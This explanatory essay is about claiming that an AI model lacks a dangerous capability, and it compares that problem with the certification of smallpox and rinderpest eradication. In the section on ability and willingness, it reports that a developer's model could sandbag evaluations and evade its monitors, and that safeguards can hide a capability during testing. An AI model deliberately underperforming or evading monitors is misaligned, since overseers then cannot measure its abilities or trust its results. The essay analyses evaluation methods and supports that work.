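# Certifying that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, with lessons from smallpox and rinderpest

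## What a claim of absence asserts

Companies that build large AI models test them for hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. If a model fails every test, the company must decide what it can claim. Saying that the model lacks an ability is a claim about every user and every future attempt, but the testers have observed only the tasks they set. Public health and veterinary authorities faced the same problem decades earlier with smallpox, a human disease, and rinderpest, a cattle plague. They had to state that each disease no longer existed anywhere, based only on searches that had found nothing.

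A claim of absence states that something, such as an infection or a capability, is not present above a given level within a given scope and period. It needs these limits because no finite search can support a stronger claim. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024), a survey of veterinary methods, explains that absolute proof that a population is free of an infection would require testing every individual at once with a test that never errs. No such test exists, and nobody can test a whole population at one time, so veterinary services test samples and try to quantify the remaining uncertainty. For an AI model, it is hard even to define what testing everything would mean, because there is no fixed list of possible prompts, tools and users.

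### Terms for describing a search

Suppose the owner of a block of 100 flats hires a handler with a trained dog to look for bedbugs.

Test sensitivity is the probability that one test gives a positive result when the thing tested for is present. A dog that barks in nine of every ten infested flats has a sensitivity of 0.9. Specificity is the probability that a test gives a negative result when the thing is absent, so a dog that stays quiet in 95 of every 100 clean flats has a specificity of 0.95. A dog that barks in every flat has perfect sensitivity but is useless, because its barking doesn't distinguish infested flats from clean ones.

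Design prevalence is the lowest level of infection (or rate of success, for AI) that the designers of a survey set out to detect. The owner might ask for a search good enough to catch an infestation of five flats or more. Surveillance sensitivity is then the probability that the whole system of searches and tests finds at least one case if the thing is present at the design prevalence. Say the dog visits 30 flats picked at random. If five of the 100 have bedbugs, it has about a 0.80 chance of barking in at least one of those five. That is lower than its sensitivity in a single flat, because it will probably never enter most of the infested ones. If only one flat has bedbugs, the chance drops to 0.27. (Survey designers run this sum backwards to get a sample size.)

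A false clearance is a claim of absence that people accept although the thing is present. For example, tenants believe the owner who says their building has no bedbugs, but there are bedbugs in flat 71.

Veterinary statisticians put the burden of proof on whoever wants to declare freedom from infection. They start from the hypothesis that the infection is present at the design prevalence or above, and they reject it only if a search that found nothing would have been very unlikely to miss an infection at that level. This procedure does not rule out an infection below the design prevalence. For example, an honest survey designed to detect five infested flats could miss a single one.

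### What a clean result is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing is present, and let S be the surveillance sensitivity. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either the thing is absent, which has probability 1 − p, or it is present and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − S). The probability of absence after a clean result is the first of these as a share of both:

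$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p(1-S)}$$

The formula assumes that a search of an uninfected population will end with no confirmed cases. A single test can give a false positive, but when an infection is rare or absent, investigators follow up each positive, as the bedbug handler does by lifting the mattress, until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false.

With p = 0.5 and S = 0.95, the probability of absence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 0.95. If S is 0.5 and p stays the same, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. Other values of p give quite different results.

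| Probability of presence before the search (p) | Probability of absence if S = 0.5 | Probability of absence if S = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

How strongly a clean result supports a claim of absence depends on how good the search was. At S = 0, the search cannot find anything, so the formula returns 1 − p, the probability of absence the searchers started with. A weak search and a strong one look the same from the outside when both find nothing, so testers need separate evidence of how good their search was. If p is 0.5 and testers believe that S is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, they will report a 0.95 probability of absence when the correct figure is 0.67, and the clean result will not reveal the error.

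The result also depends on p, so a weak search for something already unlikely can give the same 0.95 as a strong search for something with even odds of being present. In the first case, nearly all of that confidence existed before the search. A veterinary service can base p on a region's history of outbreaks. There is no agreed figure for a new AI model, so a developer and a critic can accept the same test results but disagree about what they establish.

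The veterinary review describes three kinds of standard that authorities have used. One requires only a stated surveillance sensitivity and leaves p out. Another requires a stated probability of freedom from disease, which depends on p. The third multiplies the probability of a false clearance by the harm it would cause, so a more harmful mistake justifies a better search. Under that last standard, a 5% chance of error might be tolerable for a cattle infection that lowers milk yields, but it would be hard to defend for help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

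Confidence that a population is free of an infection also falls over time unless the search is repeated, because the infection can be reintroduced. An online calculator from the veterinary epidemiology company Ausvet, *Confidence of population freedom for multiple time periods*, computes this confidence from its prior value, the sensitivity of surveillance in each period and the risk of reintroduction in that period. If confidence starts at 0.95, as in the worked example, and the risk of reintroduction over the following year is 10%, the probability of freedom falls to about 0.86 before anyone searches again. If the authorities repeat an equally good search every year, their confidence after each search rises until it levels off at about 0.994.

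### What a claim about an AI model has to specify

Before a survey begins, its designers have to define what counts as a case, the population, the period, and the design prevalence. AI testers have to make much the same choices. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability in terms of a threat model, meaning a specific adversary and a specific scope. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the physical constraints that remain.

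The claim has to name the underlying model, not just the product. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as separate products, but its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. "Fable does not help with this" could therefore be true even if the same statement about Mythos is false.

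A claim of absence also has to specify who is using the model, because the same assistance may be worthless to a novice without a laboratory but valuable to a team that has one. Specifying the outcome is just as important. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The claim "no uplift for novices" is consistent with the second result but not the first. We can't infer much from either result about experts or later models.

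The next parts of the claim are the tools and the elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When OpenAI's experts tested whether its model GPT-6 Astra could attack a hardened web browser, they gave it the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards that accompanied the release, reports that the first working exploit came after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some production defences. Success against the official release took 12 more hours. A tester with a one-day limit would have seen no exploit and could honestly have reported zero successes.

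A capability threshold is the level of a hazardous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It serves the same purpose as a veterinary case definition, which specifies in advance which finding would make a country lose its disease-free status. AI thresholds are often looser. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic based its verdict on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch, and on expert ratings, none of which put the model at the level of a world-leading expert. This evidence is relevant, but assessing it takes a lot of judgment. The blogger Mowshowitz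 (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same verdict on the next version but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have reversed it.

OpenAI publishes numbers for some of its biological tests. On a task about how coronaviruses enter cells, it set an indicative threshold of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42. A numerical threshold makes the claim checkable, but OpenAI calls this one difficult to set, and danger may not begin at 0.75. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's revisions, so a claim that a model has not crossed a threshold needs to state which version it uses.

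Last, the claim needs an end date. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below Critical, the highest level of its risk framework, because in testing they could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in another model, Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them. The July statement may well remain true of GPT-5.6, but anyone who read it as a statement about what OpenAI's models can do would have been wrong within two months. A claim about a single unchanged model can also become outdated if somebody finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to better tools.

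A usable claim might read: "Version 3 of this model, even without its safeguards, brings a biology graduate with web search and 40 hours to the level defined in the developer's March policy at most one time in twenty. This claim expires in six months or when the developer changes the model." This is clumsier than "the model cannot help make weapons", but a critic can see which part to challenge. Developers use such claims in an inability argument, a longer structured case that a system is too weak to cause the harm in question.

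### Ability and willingness

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and they add separate filters, called classifiers, that block such exchanges. Both measures make a model fail a test of dangerous ability without reducing that ability, so a refusal does not show that the model lacks it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows unusually clearly how safeguards can hide a capability, because this nonprofit evaluator tested the same underlying model under several safeguard configurations. One task measured the ability to get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. A variant with no biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%. Someone who tested only the updated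 variant would have recorded no successes and learned nothing about what the model could do.

Testers therefore try to remove refusals before they measure. Anthropic ran several of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a saved version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards, because refusals had lowered the scores. Even this snapshot refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions. The drawback is that testers are then measuring a slightly different model from the one that goes on sale. Anthropic noted, for instance, that some of the errors its reviewers saw may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

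Researchers who try to delete an ability run into the same difficulty. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused nearly everything after some of their parameters were pruned, including requests to explain why a prompt was harmful. Because of these refusals, the experimenters could not tell whether the underlying abilities had survived, so they wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling.

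A refusal is easy to see, but sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test of its abilities, produces a wrong answer that may look like an honest failure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model could sandbag without detection by the company's monitors. OpenAI found this in tests where it pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding shows that the model can hide an ability but not whether it does so unprompted.

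### Where absence is still an open question

Nobody can now claim that the leading models lack certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks that exploit them, without human direction. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have the same Critical rating, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons.

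The question is still open for weaker models, and for frontier models when the capability is designing novel weapons. Anthropic still judges that its models have not crossed its threshold for that capability, but it called its June 2026 verdict on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

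## How the smallpox programme tested its own search

In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states, declared the world free of smallpox. The last person known to have caught it naturally, Ali Maow Maalin, had fallen ill in Merca, Somalia, in October 1977. Before and after his case, health workers in dozens of countries searched for unreported cases. WHO's staff knew that a careless search would find nothing even if smallpox remained, so they put much of their effort into checking the searchers, the laboratories and the reporting systems. Independent commissions then judged the evidence.

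### Why no visible cases meant no smallpox

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, had two varieties. Variola major killed many of its victims and scarred most of the survivors. Variola minor was milder and seldom left scars.

*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, gives three biological reasons why a search for sick people could show whether smallpox was gone. The virus had no animal reservoir, so it could not survive in another species and return to humans. Infections without symptoms were rare, and people who had them did not pass the virus on. The virus also did not lie dormant in people who had recovered. Smallpox could therefore persist only through an unbroken chain of visibly ill people, each infecting the next.

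Few diseases meet all these conditions. Health authorities had once hoped to eradicate yellow fever, but that goal became untenable in the mid-1930s, when researchers realised that animals carried the virus. Plague lives in rodents and tuberculosis can stay latent for decades, so a country with no patients could still have either infection. For smallpox, a WHO expert committee was able in 1971 to define eradication simply as the elimination of clinical illness caused by the virus. (This left aside the virus kept in laboratory freezers.)

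### Two years without a case

WHO would not consider a country free of smallpox until at least two years after its last known case, a period that was chosen arbitrarily. WHO's Director-General had suggested three years in 1962, probably borrowing the figure from the malaria programme, and scientists settled on two in 1967 without much discussion. By 1971, some evidence supported the choice. The expert committee noted that countries with reasonably effective surveillance found any remaining pockets of smallpox within 12 months, which was half the required wait.

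In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks turned up after health services thought they had stopped smallpox. The gaps lasted 10 to 34 weeks, well within the two years the rule required. These figures come only from outbreaks that somebody eventually found, so they could understate how long smallpox could go undetected. After its success in India, WHO's smallpox unit thought one year would be enough where surveillance had stayed strong, but it kept to two years as a precaution.

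CDC's *SEP Report* (1970), a bulletin from the smallpox programme of the US Center for Disease Control, describes how smallpox spread undetected in Nigeria. The country had seven months of negative reports, from August 1969 to March 1970. During that time, health workers investigated 82 suspected cases and concluded that none was smallpox. Four outbreaks with 75 cases then came to light. People had been catching the disease since October 1969 at the latest, and the chain of infection probably went back to outbreaks already known in spring 1969.

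In the town of Ilorin, surveyors examined 5,000 people for scars and estimated that 0.1% of the population, or 300 people, had caught smallpox in the previous 12 months. Official reports for the same period listed nine cases, or 3% of the estimated total. The estimate is rough, since 0.1% of 5,000 is only five people. But even if the true number was 100, the authorities had heard about fewer than one case in ten.

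A reporting system this poor can still provide good evidence of absence if it runs for long enough. Suppose that each case has a probability r of reaching the authorities, independently of the others. The probability that they hear about at least one of n cases is

$$P(\text{at least one report}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

With r = 0.03, this comes to 0.26 after ten cases, 0.95 after 100 and more than 0.999 after 300. A chain of smallpox infections would need many hundreds of cases to last for years. The longer a country went without a report, the more cases a hidden chain would have produced, so weaker surveillance would have been enough to detect it.

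The formula is too optimistic because cases are not reported independently of one another. A district officer who hides one case will probably hide the next, and cases in a valley without a clinic may all go unreported, however many there are.

WHO relied on this reasoning in western Africa, where the last case occurred in Nigeria in May 1970. Surveillance stayed intensive for about two years, then declined sharply when American aid ended. By 1976, when WHO wanted to assess the region, many of the staff had left and records were scattered or lost. But in the almost six years since the last case, the region's health services had noticed several cases of human monkeypox, which resembles smallpox, as well as outbreaks of unusual diseases such as Lassa fever. News of those outbreaks had reached central health officials within 12 months. The same services were unlikely to have overlooked variola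 major for six years.

Geography usually helped too, because the virus soon runs out of people to infect in a small, isolated population, and in a city there would be too many patients to miss. The Ogaden desert in eastern Ethiopia was an exception, because variola minor could keep spreading for many months among fairly small groups there.

### Active searches and the people who checked them

WHO did not want to depend on clinics to report cases, so it had most countries send out mobile search teams. The teams usually aimed to reach communities that together held at least 20 to 25% of the population. They favoured places with schools and health units, which drew people from a wide area, and made special visits to places where hidden smallpox was most likely, such as border districts and the sites of the last known outbreaks. In schools they showed a card with a picture of a child with smallpox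 and asked whether anyone had seen the disease. D. A. Henderson, who directed the campaign, said in an interview that children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that was going on in their villages (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

In the last countries to have smallpox (Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Somalia), searchers went house to house across the whole country. *Certification by International Commissions*, another chapter of the WHO history, reports that 115,347 searchers in India visited 668,332 villages, about 99% of the total, in the autumn of 1976. They found 41,485 cases of chickenpox and no smallpox.

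When India began its smallpox searches in 1973, health workers found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had been reporting none, as Henderson and Klepac recount. This is strong evidence that the searches worked while smallpox was common, but weaker evidence that they still worked in 1976, when searchers had seen no smallpox for more than a year and might have stopped looking carefully.

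WHO therefore insisted that separate teams check the searchers' work. These teams picked houses and villages at random from those the searchers had visited, went there and asked whether anyone had come. They covered up to 10% of the visited places each month. After the autumn search of 1976, Indian assessors went to 107,409 villages and confirmed that searchers had been to 97% of them. They also questioned about three million households, of which 86% had seen a searcher. Pakistan went further and sent teams from one province to assess the searches in another.

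The programme sometimes had to change its methods. In 1977 surveillance teams in Ethiopia were due to visit each of the country's farmers' associations, cooperatives of about 500 to 1,000 people, four times a year. *The Completion of Global Certification*, the chapter on the final countries, reports that the teams reached 86% of the associations, but visited some only once and others many times. The programme abandoned this scheme in 1978. In a new search from November 1978 to April 1979, workers reached 20,322 of the 20,828 associations.

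Ethiopian teams also returned to the sites of the last known outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts where smallpox had occurred since 1971. They found two unrecorded outbreaks. Both had occurred before August 1976, the date of the country's last known case, so the two-year waiting period did not restart. War and resettlement kept the teams out of the other 35 districts.

### Scars as a record of past cases

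A house-to-house search finds people who are ill now or whose neighbours remember an illness. Scars let surveyors find older cases. About 70% of variola major survivors in Asia had permanent facial pockmarks, and the rate was slightly lower in parts of Africa. Surveyors looked for five or more depressed scars at least 2 millimetres across, then asked when the person had been ill, which most villagers could remember precisely.

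Henderson argued for using scars to detect missed smallpox in western Africa. If the disease had continued there unnoticed for four years, it would have infected many people. Two-thirds of them would still have scars, and most would be children, whom surveyors could examine quickly at school. Some older children would have scars from the years when smallpox was known to be present. These children served as positive controls, which are known positives used to check that a search can find what it is looking for. If a team reported no scarred children of any age, its supervisors had reason to doubt its work.

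Teams in 15 western African countries examined 6.5 million people, mostly in 1975, and found more than 8,000 with pockmarks. The teams could evidently recognise scars, but they found none on children under six, who were born after smallpox was thought to have stopped. They skipped small, remote villages, assuming that any continuing smallpox would have reached the larger towns by then.

In Burma the positive control exposed a bad survey. National teams examined 1.97 million children aged 5 to 14 in 1977 and reported no pockmarks. Later that year, members of the visiting international commission looked at about 58,000 people and found 399 with pockmarks. Age explains part of the difference, since only 14 of the 399 were under 14. But the commission had seen about 34,000 children, and at that rate the national teams should have found several hundred with scars. The WHO history suggests that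 the teams may have misunderstood what counted as a pockmark. Their result was therefore very weak evidence, despite the huge sample. The commission's survey was more useful. The most recent infection it found dated from a known outbreak in 1968.

Bangladesh produced much better evidence. In the second half of 1976, surveyors examined a random sample of about 1% of the population under 20, or 465,892 people. They found 3,367 who had caught smallpox before 1972. The table compares the infections from 1972 onward with the number of cases Bangladesh reported at the time.

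| Year of infection | People with pockmarks in the 1976 survey | Smallpox cases reported that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 417 | 10,754 |
| 1973 | 329 | 32,711 |
| 1974 | 139 | 16,485 |
| 1975 | 54 | 13,798 |
| 1976 | 0 | 0 |

The survey found people who had been infected in every year that smallpox was present, including the last, so finding none for 1976 is some evidence that transmission had stopped. The survey also provides a rough check on the official reports. Since the sample was 1%, the 417 people infected in 1972 represent about 42,000 scarred young people, almost four times the number of cases reported for all ages. The true gap must have been wider, because the survey left out adults, people who had died and survivors without scars. For 1975 the same calculation gives only 5,400, well below the number reported, so reporting had apparently improved a great deal by the time the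 disease disappeared.

### Chickenpox, rumours and laboratory samples

Scar surveys were almost useless where people had caught only variola minor. In Somalia, investigators re-examined patients a year after recovery and found five or more facial pockmarks on just 7% of them. WHO therefore did not use the method in Somalia, Ethiopia or Brazil.

The smallpox programme used chickenpox to test its search. Doctors sometimes confused the two diseases, and WHO reasoned that a surveillance system able to find a large share of chickenpox cases would probably find smallpox too. Health workers tried to take a sample from at least one patient in each chickenpox outbreak, especially if someone had died. They also sampled patients who had never been vaccinated against smallpox or whose rash covered the palms and soles. During a national search in January 1976, Pakistan paid its searchers one rupee for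 every chickenpox case they recorded. Health workers in Somalia investigated 31,199 cases of fever with rash between January 1978 and September 1979, and none was smallpox.

This is good evidence that the system could find people with rashes in remote places. It is weaker evidence that the system could find cases people were deliberately hiding, because a family or official had much less reason to hide chickenpox than smallpox.

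India introduced the rumour register in 1974. Health offices first used it to list smallpox cases, and later to record every case of fever with rash, including the patient's name, age, village and vaccination status. A qualified person had to investigate each entry. Indian registers for 1976 contain 1,951,487 cases. In 1978, WHO opened a register in Geneva for reports from anywhere in the world.

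When smallpox was common, doctors rarely needed a laboratory to recognise it. As cases became scarce, a single wrong diagnosis mattered more, and health workers sent far more specimens to WHO's two main testing centres, in Atlanta and Moscow. The centres tested 288 specimens in 1974, 4,650 in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979. None was positive after October 1977. About three-quarters of the specimens from 1978 and 1979 came from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, where smallpox had most recently occurred.

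A long run of negative results might also mean that a laboratory could no longer detect the virus. Indonesian laboratories tested for smallpox by trying to grow the virus on the membranes of chick embryos, where the chickenpox virus does not grow. Technicians could therefore process hundreds of chickenpox samples without seeing a positive. To check their work and keep up their morale, the programme occasionally sent them material from smallpox vaccinations, which contained vaccinia, a related virus that does grow on the membrane. The laboratories recovered vaccinia from seven samples in 1972 and 1973. In India, the programme tried to collect two specimens from each suspected case and send one to the national laboratory and the other to a WHO centre. The two sets of virus-growing tests agreed completely.

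False alarms needed just as much care. In 1977 and 1978, health workers collected 151 specimens in the Ogaden, and microscopists saw poxvirus particles in four. Two of these grew vaccinia, because workers had lifted the scabs with needles already used for vaccination. The other two grew nothing. An epidemiologist traced one of the two patients and ruled out smallpox, but nobody could re-examine the other. For that patient's specimen, WHO had to rely on eight months of intensive searching in the same district, which found no smallpox.

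### The reward and the cases people hid

All these methods could fail if people who knew about a case kept quiet, and officials often had a motive to do so. In Indonesia, local officials suppressed reports because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case might be transferred as a penalty, because superiors took the case as proof that the officer had not vaccinated thoroughly.

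Indonesia responded by offering money to anyone who reported a confirmed case, and most Asian countries that still had smallpox copied the idea. The offer showed that the government wanted to hear about cases. If a health officer still tried to suppress one, junior staff could report it themselves and claim the money. The payments rose as cases became rarer. India offered 100 rupees by the end of 1974 and 1,000 rupees, about US$100, from July 1975. In 1978 WHO announced a reward of US$1,000 for the first person anywhere to report a laboratory-confirmed case caught from another person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the reward.

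The reward also helped measure the search itself. Assessors asked people whether they had heard of it, how much it was and where to report a case. Since governments changed the amount from time to time, an out-of-date answer suggested that no searcher had visited recently. In India, 83% of the households questioned after the autumn search of 1976 knew about the reward. In Somalia, where nomadic herders made up about half the population, 75% of the nomads questioned in the second quarter of 1979 knew about it. These figures measure awareness, not willingness to report, though the reward could only motivate people who knew about it.

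Some western African governments rejected the idea, and other countries worried that people would start to expect payment for reporting other diseases. WHO later found no evidence that this happened.

Sometimes news of smallpox came from people outside the official system. In 1971, neither the government nor WHO knew about serious outbreaks in the Salt Lake refugee camp in West Bengal, India. An American epidemiologist noticed people with smallpox in a television news film shot at the camp and raised the alarm.

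According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the national governments of Iran and Iraq also suppressed reports, so WHO wrongly counted Iran as free of continuing smallpox from 1970 to 1972, and Iraq from 1971 to 1972. Iran may have reported no cases for the two years that the rule required. Two years without reports was therefore weak evidence that smallpox had gone, unless outsiders could check that somebody was searching for cases.

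Somalia nearly caused WHO to declare the world free of smallpox too early. *Somalia and Djibouti* reports that the government admitted to 38 imported cases between 1972 and February 1976 but claimed that these had led to only four more. Foreign embassies had told WHO about imported cases long before the government did. In late September 1976, seven weeks after the last outbreak in Ethiopia, WHO was preparing to announce that smallpox was gone, subject to a final search, when Somalia reported new cases in its capital, Mogadishu.

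WHO sent experienced epidemiologists, but the Somali authorities did not let them visit outbreak sites or travel widely. By January 1977 the epidemiologists thought they had stopped the spread in Mogadishu. In March the government agreed to a nationwide search, and the searchers soon found smallpox throughout the south. Somalia recorded more than 3,000 cases that year, the last of which was Maalin's in October.

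## How rinderpest surveys sampled an infection hidden by vaccination

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, was a viral disease of cattle, buffalo and yaks. The virus, a close relative of the measles virus, also infected sheep, goats, pigs and many wild animals, including antelopes and giraffes. In herds without immunity, it could kill 95% or more of the animals it infected. When it reached the valleys of northern Pakistan in 1994, about 50,000 cattle and yaks died within a few months. The *EMPRES Transboundary Animal Diseases Bulletin* (2011) of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) dates the last evidence of circulating virus to 2001. That evidence came from the Kenyan part of the Somali ecosystem, a herding region that spans parts of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia.

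*The Global Effort to Eradicate Rinderpest* (Roeder and Rich, 2009) lists features that made eradication possible, including that recovered animals did not carry the virus and were immune for life. The same was true of people who recovered from smallpox, but smallpox patients were almost always visibly ill, whereas rinderpest could pass through a herd with signs too slight to notice. Veterinary services therefore also searched for antibodies, the proteins that an immune system makes against a virus. Animals that survived rinderpest kept these in their blood for life, but so did vaccinated animals, so finding antibodies did not prove that an animal had been infected.

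### Strains too mild to notice

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, then called the OIE) set the standard for claims of freedom from rinderpest. That standard, *Surveillance for rinderpest*, explains that unvaccinated cattle populations tend to produce virulent strains and epidemics, while partly vaccinated populations favour mild strains that persist in a region. The signs of mild cases are irregular and hard to detect, so vaccinating only some of the cattle could reduce deaths while making the remaining infections harder to find. The mild strains were still dangerous because they could become virulent again, especially after reaching a distant population without immunity.

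According to WOAH's standard, rinderpest infection in antelopes and some other species generally causes no clear signs, but Roeder and Rich describe acute disease and high mortality in wildlife. Differences in species and strain probably explain much of the disagreement. Either way, a search limited to sick cattle could miss the virus.

Undetected infections had already ruined one eradication campaign. In the 1960s and 1970s, a programme called Joint Project 15 vaccinated cattle across much of Africa and brought rinderpest under control. The virus survived unnoticed in a few places, and from late 1978 it spread across the continent again. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped veterinary laboratories with testing, and its manual *Performance indicators for rinderpest surveillance* (2001) cites inadequate surveillance as a major reason for the failure.

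The next African campaign also missed an infection. *The long journey* (Njeumi, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) reports that for six years neither the campaign's staff nor the Somali veterinary authorities knew about a mild strain in southern Somalia. In 1993 the strain entered eastern Kenya, then thought to be free of rinderpest, probably with refugees' cattle. Kenyan cattle did not become noticeably ill, but estimates put the deaths among wild animals at more than 29,000 buffalo, 7,000 giraffes and 3,000 eland, a large antelope.

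### Why a country had to stop vaccinating

Antibodies suited a survey because they last long enough for a blood test to reveal an infection that had passed through the herd a year earlier. To find the virus, a veterinary team had to reach a sick animal within about five days of the start of its fever.

The vaccine interfered with this test. It contained a live but weakened form of the virus, and the immune system responded to it much as it would to rinderpest. The laboratory tests of the time could not distinguish the two responses. If surveyors found antibodies in 70 of 100 cattle in a vaccinated district, all 70 might have been vaccinated, or 60 might have been vaccinated and the other ten infected with rinderpest. Vaccination records could help, but they were rarely good enough to show which animals in a nomadic herd had been vaccinated.

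The solution was to test only animals born after vaccination had ended. Any antibodies such an animal had produced itself should have come from infection. A country therefore had to stop vaccinating, wait for a new generation to grow up and then take blood from it. Earlier surveys could show how well vaccination had worked, but not that the virus had gone.

Stopping vaccination was risky because new calves would be susceptible, and the virus could spread quickly if it was still present or came back across a border. West Africa appeared to be free of rinderpest in 1987, but its governments kept vaccinating every year for fear of reintroduction. This protected their cattle but delayed the surveys that could have shown whether the virus had gone. In the 1990s, India instead encouraged its north-central states to stop vaccinating when they had no reports of disease, though nobody had yet ruled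 out hidden infection. Later blood surveys found no sign of it.

In 1989, experts convened by the OIE drew up the steps that became known as the OIE Pathway. A country that had seen no rinderpest for two years was to stop vaccinating, declare itself provisionally free and start searching for both disease and antibodies. As Njeumi and colleagues explain, this let governments either find and deal with a hidden infection or verify that the virus was no longer spreading. As immunity declined, a surviving strain might become virulent enough for farmers to notice. If it stayed mild, it would still leave antibodies in young animals.

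The original Pathway had separate stages for freedom from disease and freedom from infection. Once most countries had gone long enough without vaccinating, WOAH accepted a single application based on two years of surveillance.

### Recognition on historical grounds

Countries that had long been free of rinderpest could avoid the blood surveys. WOAH could recognise a previously infected country as free on historical grounds if it had gone at least 25 years without detecting rinderpest or using the vaccine. The country also needed at least ten years of adequate surveillance, including monthly disease reports, and a law requiring anyone who suspected a case to report it.

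After 25 years without vaccine or known infection, almost every animal in the country would be susceptible. An outbreak would probably be severe, and people would have had many years to notice it. WHO had used similar reasoning in western Africa, where almost six years without a known smallpox case partly made up for weak surveillance. The argument is weaker for a country with remote herds that no veterinarian visits, so WOAH asked for evidence of surveillance as well as a long period without reports.

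### Telling an animal's age from its teeth

Surveys of unvaccinated animals had to account for age. Calves get antibodies from colostrum, their mother's first milk, and these can remain detectable for almost a year. A calf with a vaccinated mother could therefore test positive without having been exposed to the virus. WOAH excluded all cattle and buffalo under one year old from blood surveys.

Surveyors also had to exclude animals old enough to have been vaccinated. They judged age by the front teeth, which come through in pairs as an animal matures.

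| Permanent incisors | Age of cattle | Age of Asian buffalo |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 21 to 36 months | 24 to 48 months |
| Two pairs | 30 to 48 months | 48 to 60 months |

Suppose a country stopped vaccinating in January 2000. In January 2003, its surveyors could test cattle with one pair of permanent incisors, because even the oldest would have been born after the last vaccination. A year earlier, an animal with the same teeth could have been born in 1999 and vaccinated as a calf. For buffalo, the surveyors would have had to wait until January 2004.

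These ages are approximate, since breed and diet affect when the teeth appear. WOAH called wrong ages the most common source of error in choosing cattle for these surveys. The IAEA recommended two-year-olds, partly because surveyors could usually recognise them by their size and teeth, even where poor feeding had slowed their growth.

Animals that still had only milk teeth were also the most likely to become severely ill once they had lost their mothers' antibodies, at about one year old. Veterinarians looking for signs of rinderpest therefore paid particular attention to these animals' mouths.

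### How many herds, and how many animals in each

Contagious diseases cluster, so if rinderpest was present in a country, a few herds might have many infected animals while most had none. Testing 1,000 cattle from ten herds would reveal very little about the rest of the country. WOAH therefore required surveyors to sample in two stages, first choosing herds at random and then testing animals within each one.

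The standard set a design prevalence of 1% for herds and 5% for animals within an infected herd. Each year, a survey had to have a 95% probability of detecting rinderpest if it was present at those levels. WOAH stated that surveyors could typically achieve this by examining 300 herds in each stratum, a part of the livestock population sampled separately.

The figure of 300 follows from a short calculation. Let H be the probability that a team detects infection in an infected herd that it visits. At the design prevalence, a randomly chosen herd has a 0.01 probability of being infected, so each visit has a probability of 0.01H of revealing rinderpest. If there are many herds, the probability that n visits all fail to reveal it is

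$$(1-0.01H)^n$$

The survey needs this probability to be no more than 0.05. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.01H)}$$

If the team never misses an infected herd, H is 1 and the survey needs 299 herds. If H is 0.95, it needs 314. If the team misses half of the infected herds it visits, it needs 598. The usual figure of 300 is therefore enough only if the team detects infection in nearly every infected herd it visits.

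H depends on how many animals the team tests. With a perfect blood test and a large herd in which 5% of animals have antibodies, testing m animals gives

$$H=1-(1-0.05)^m$$

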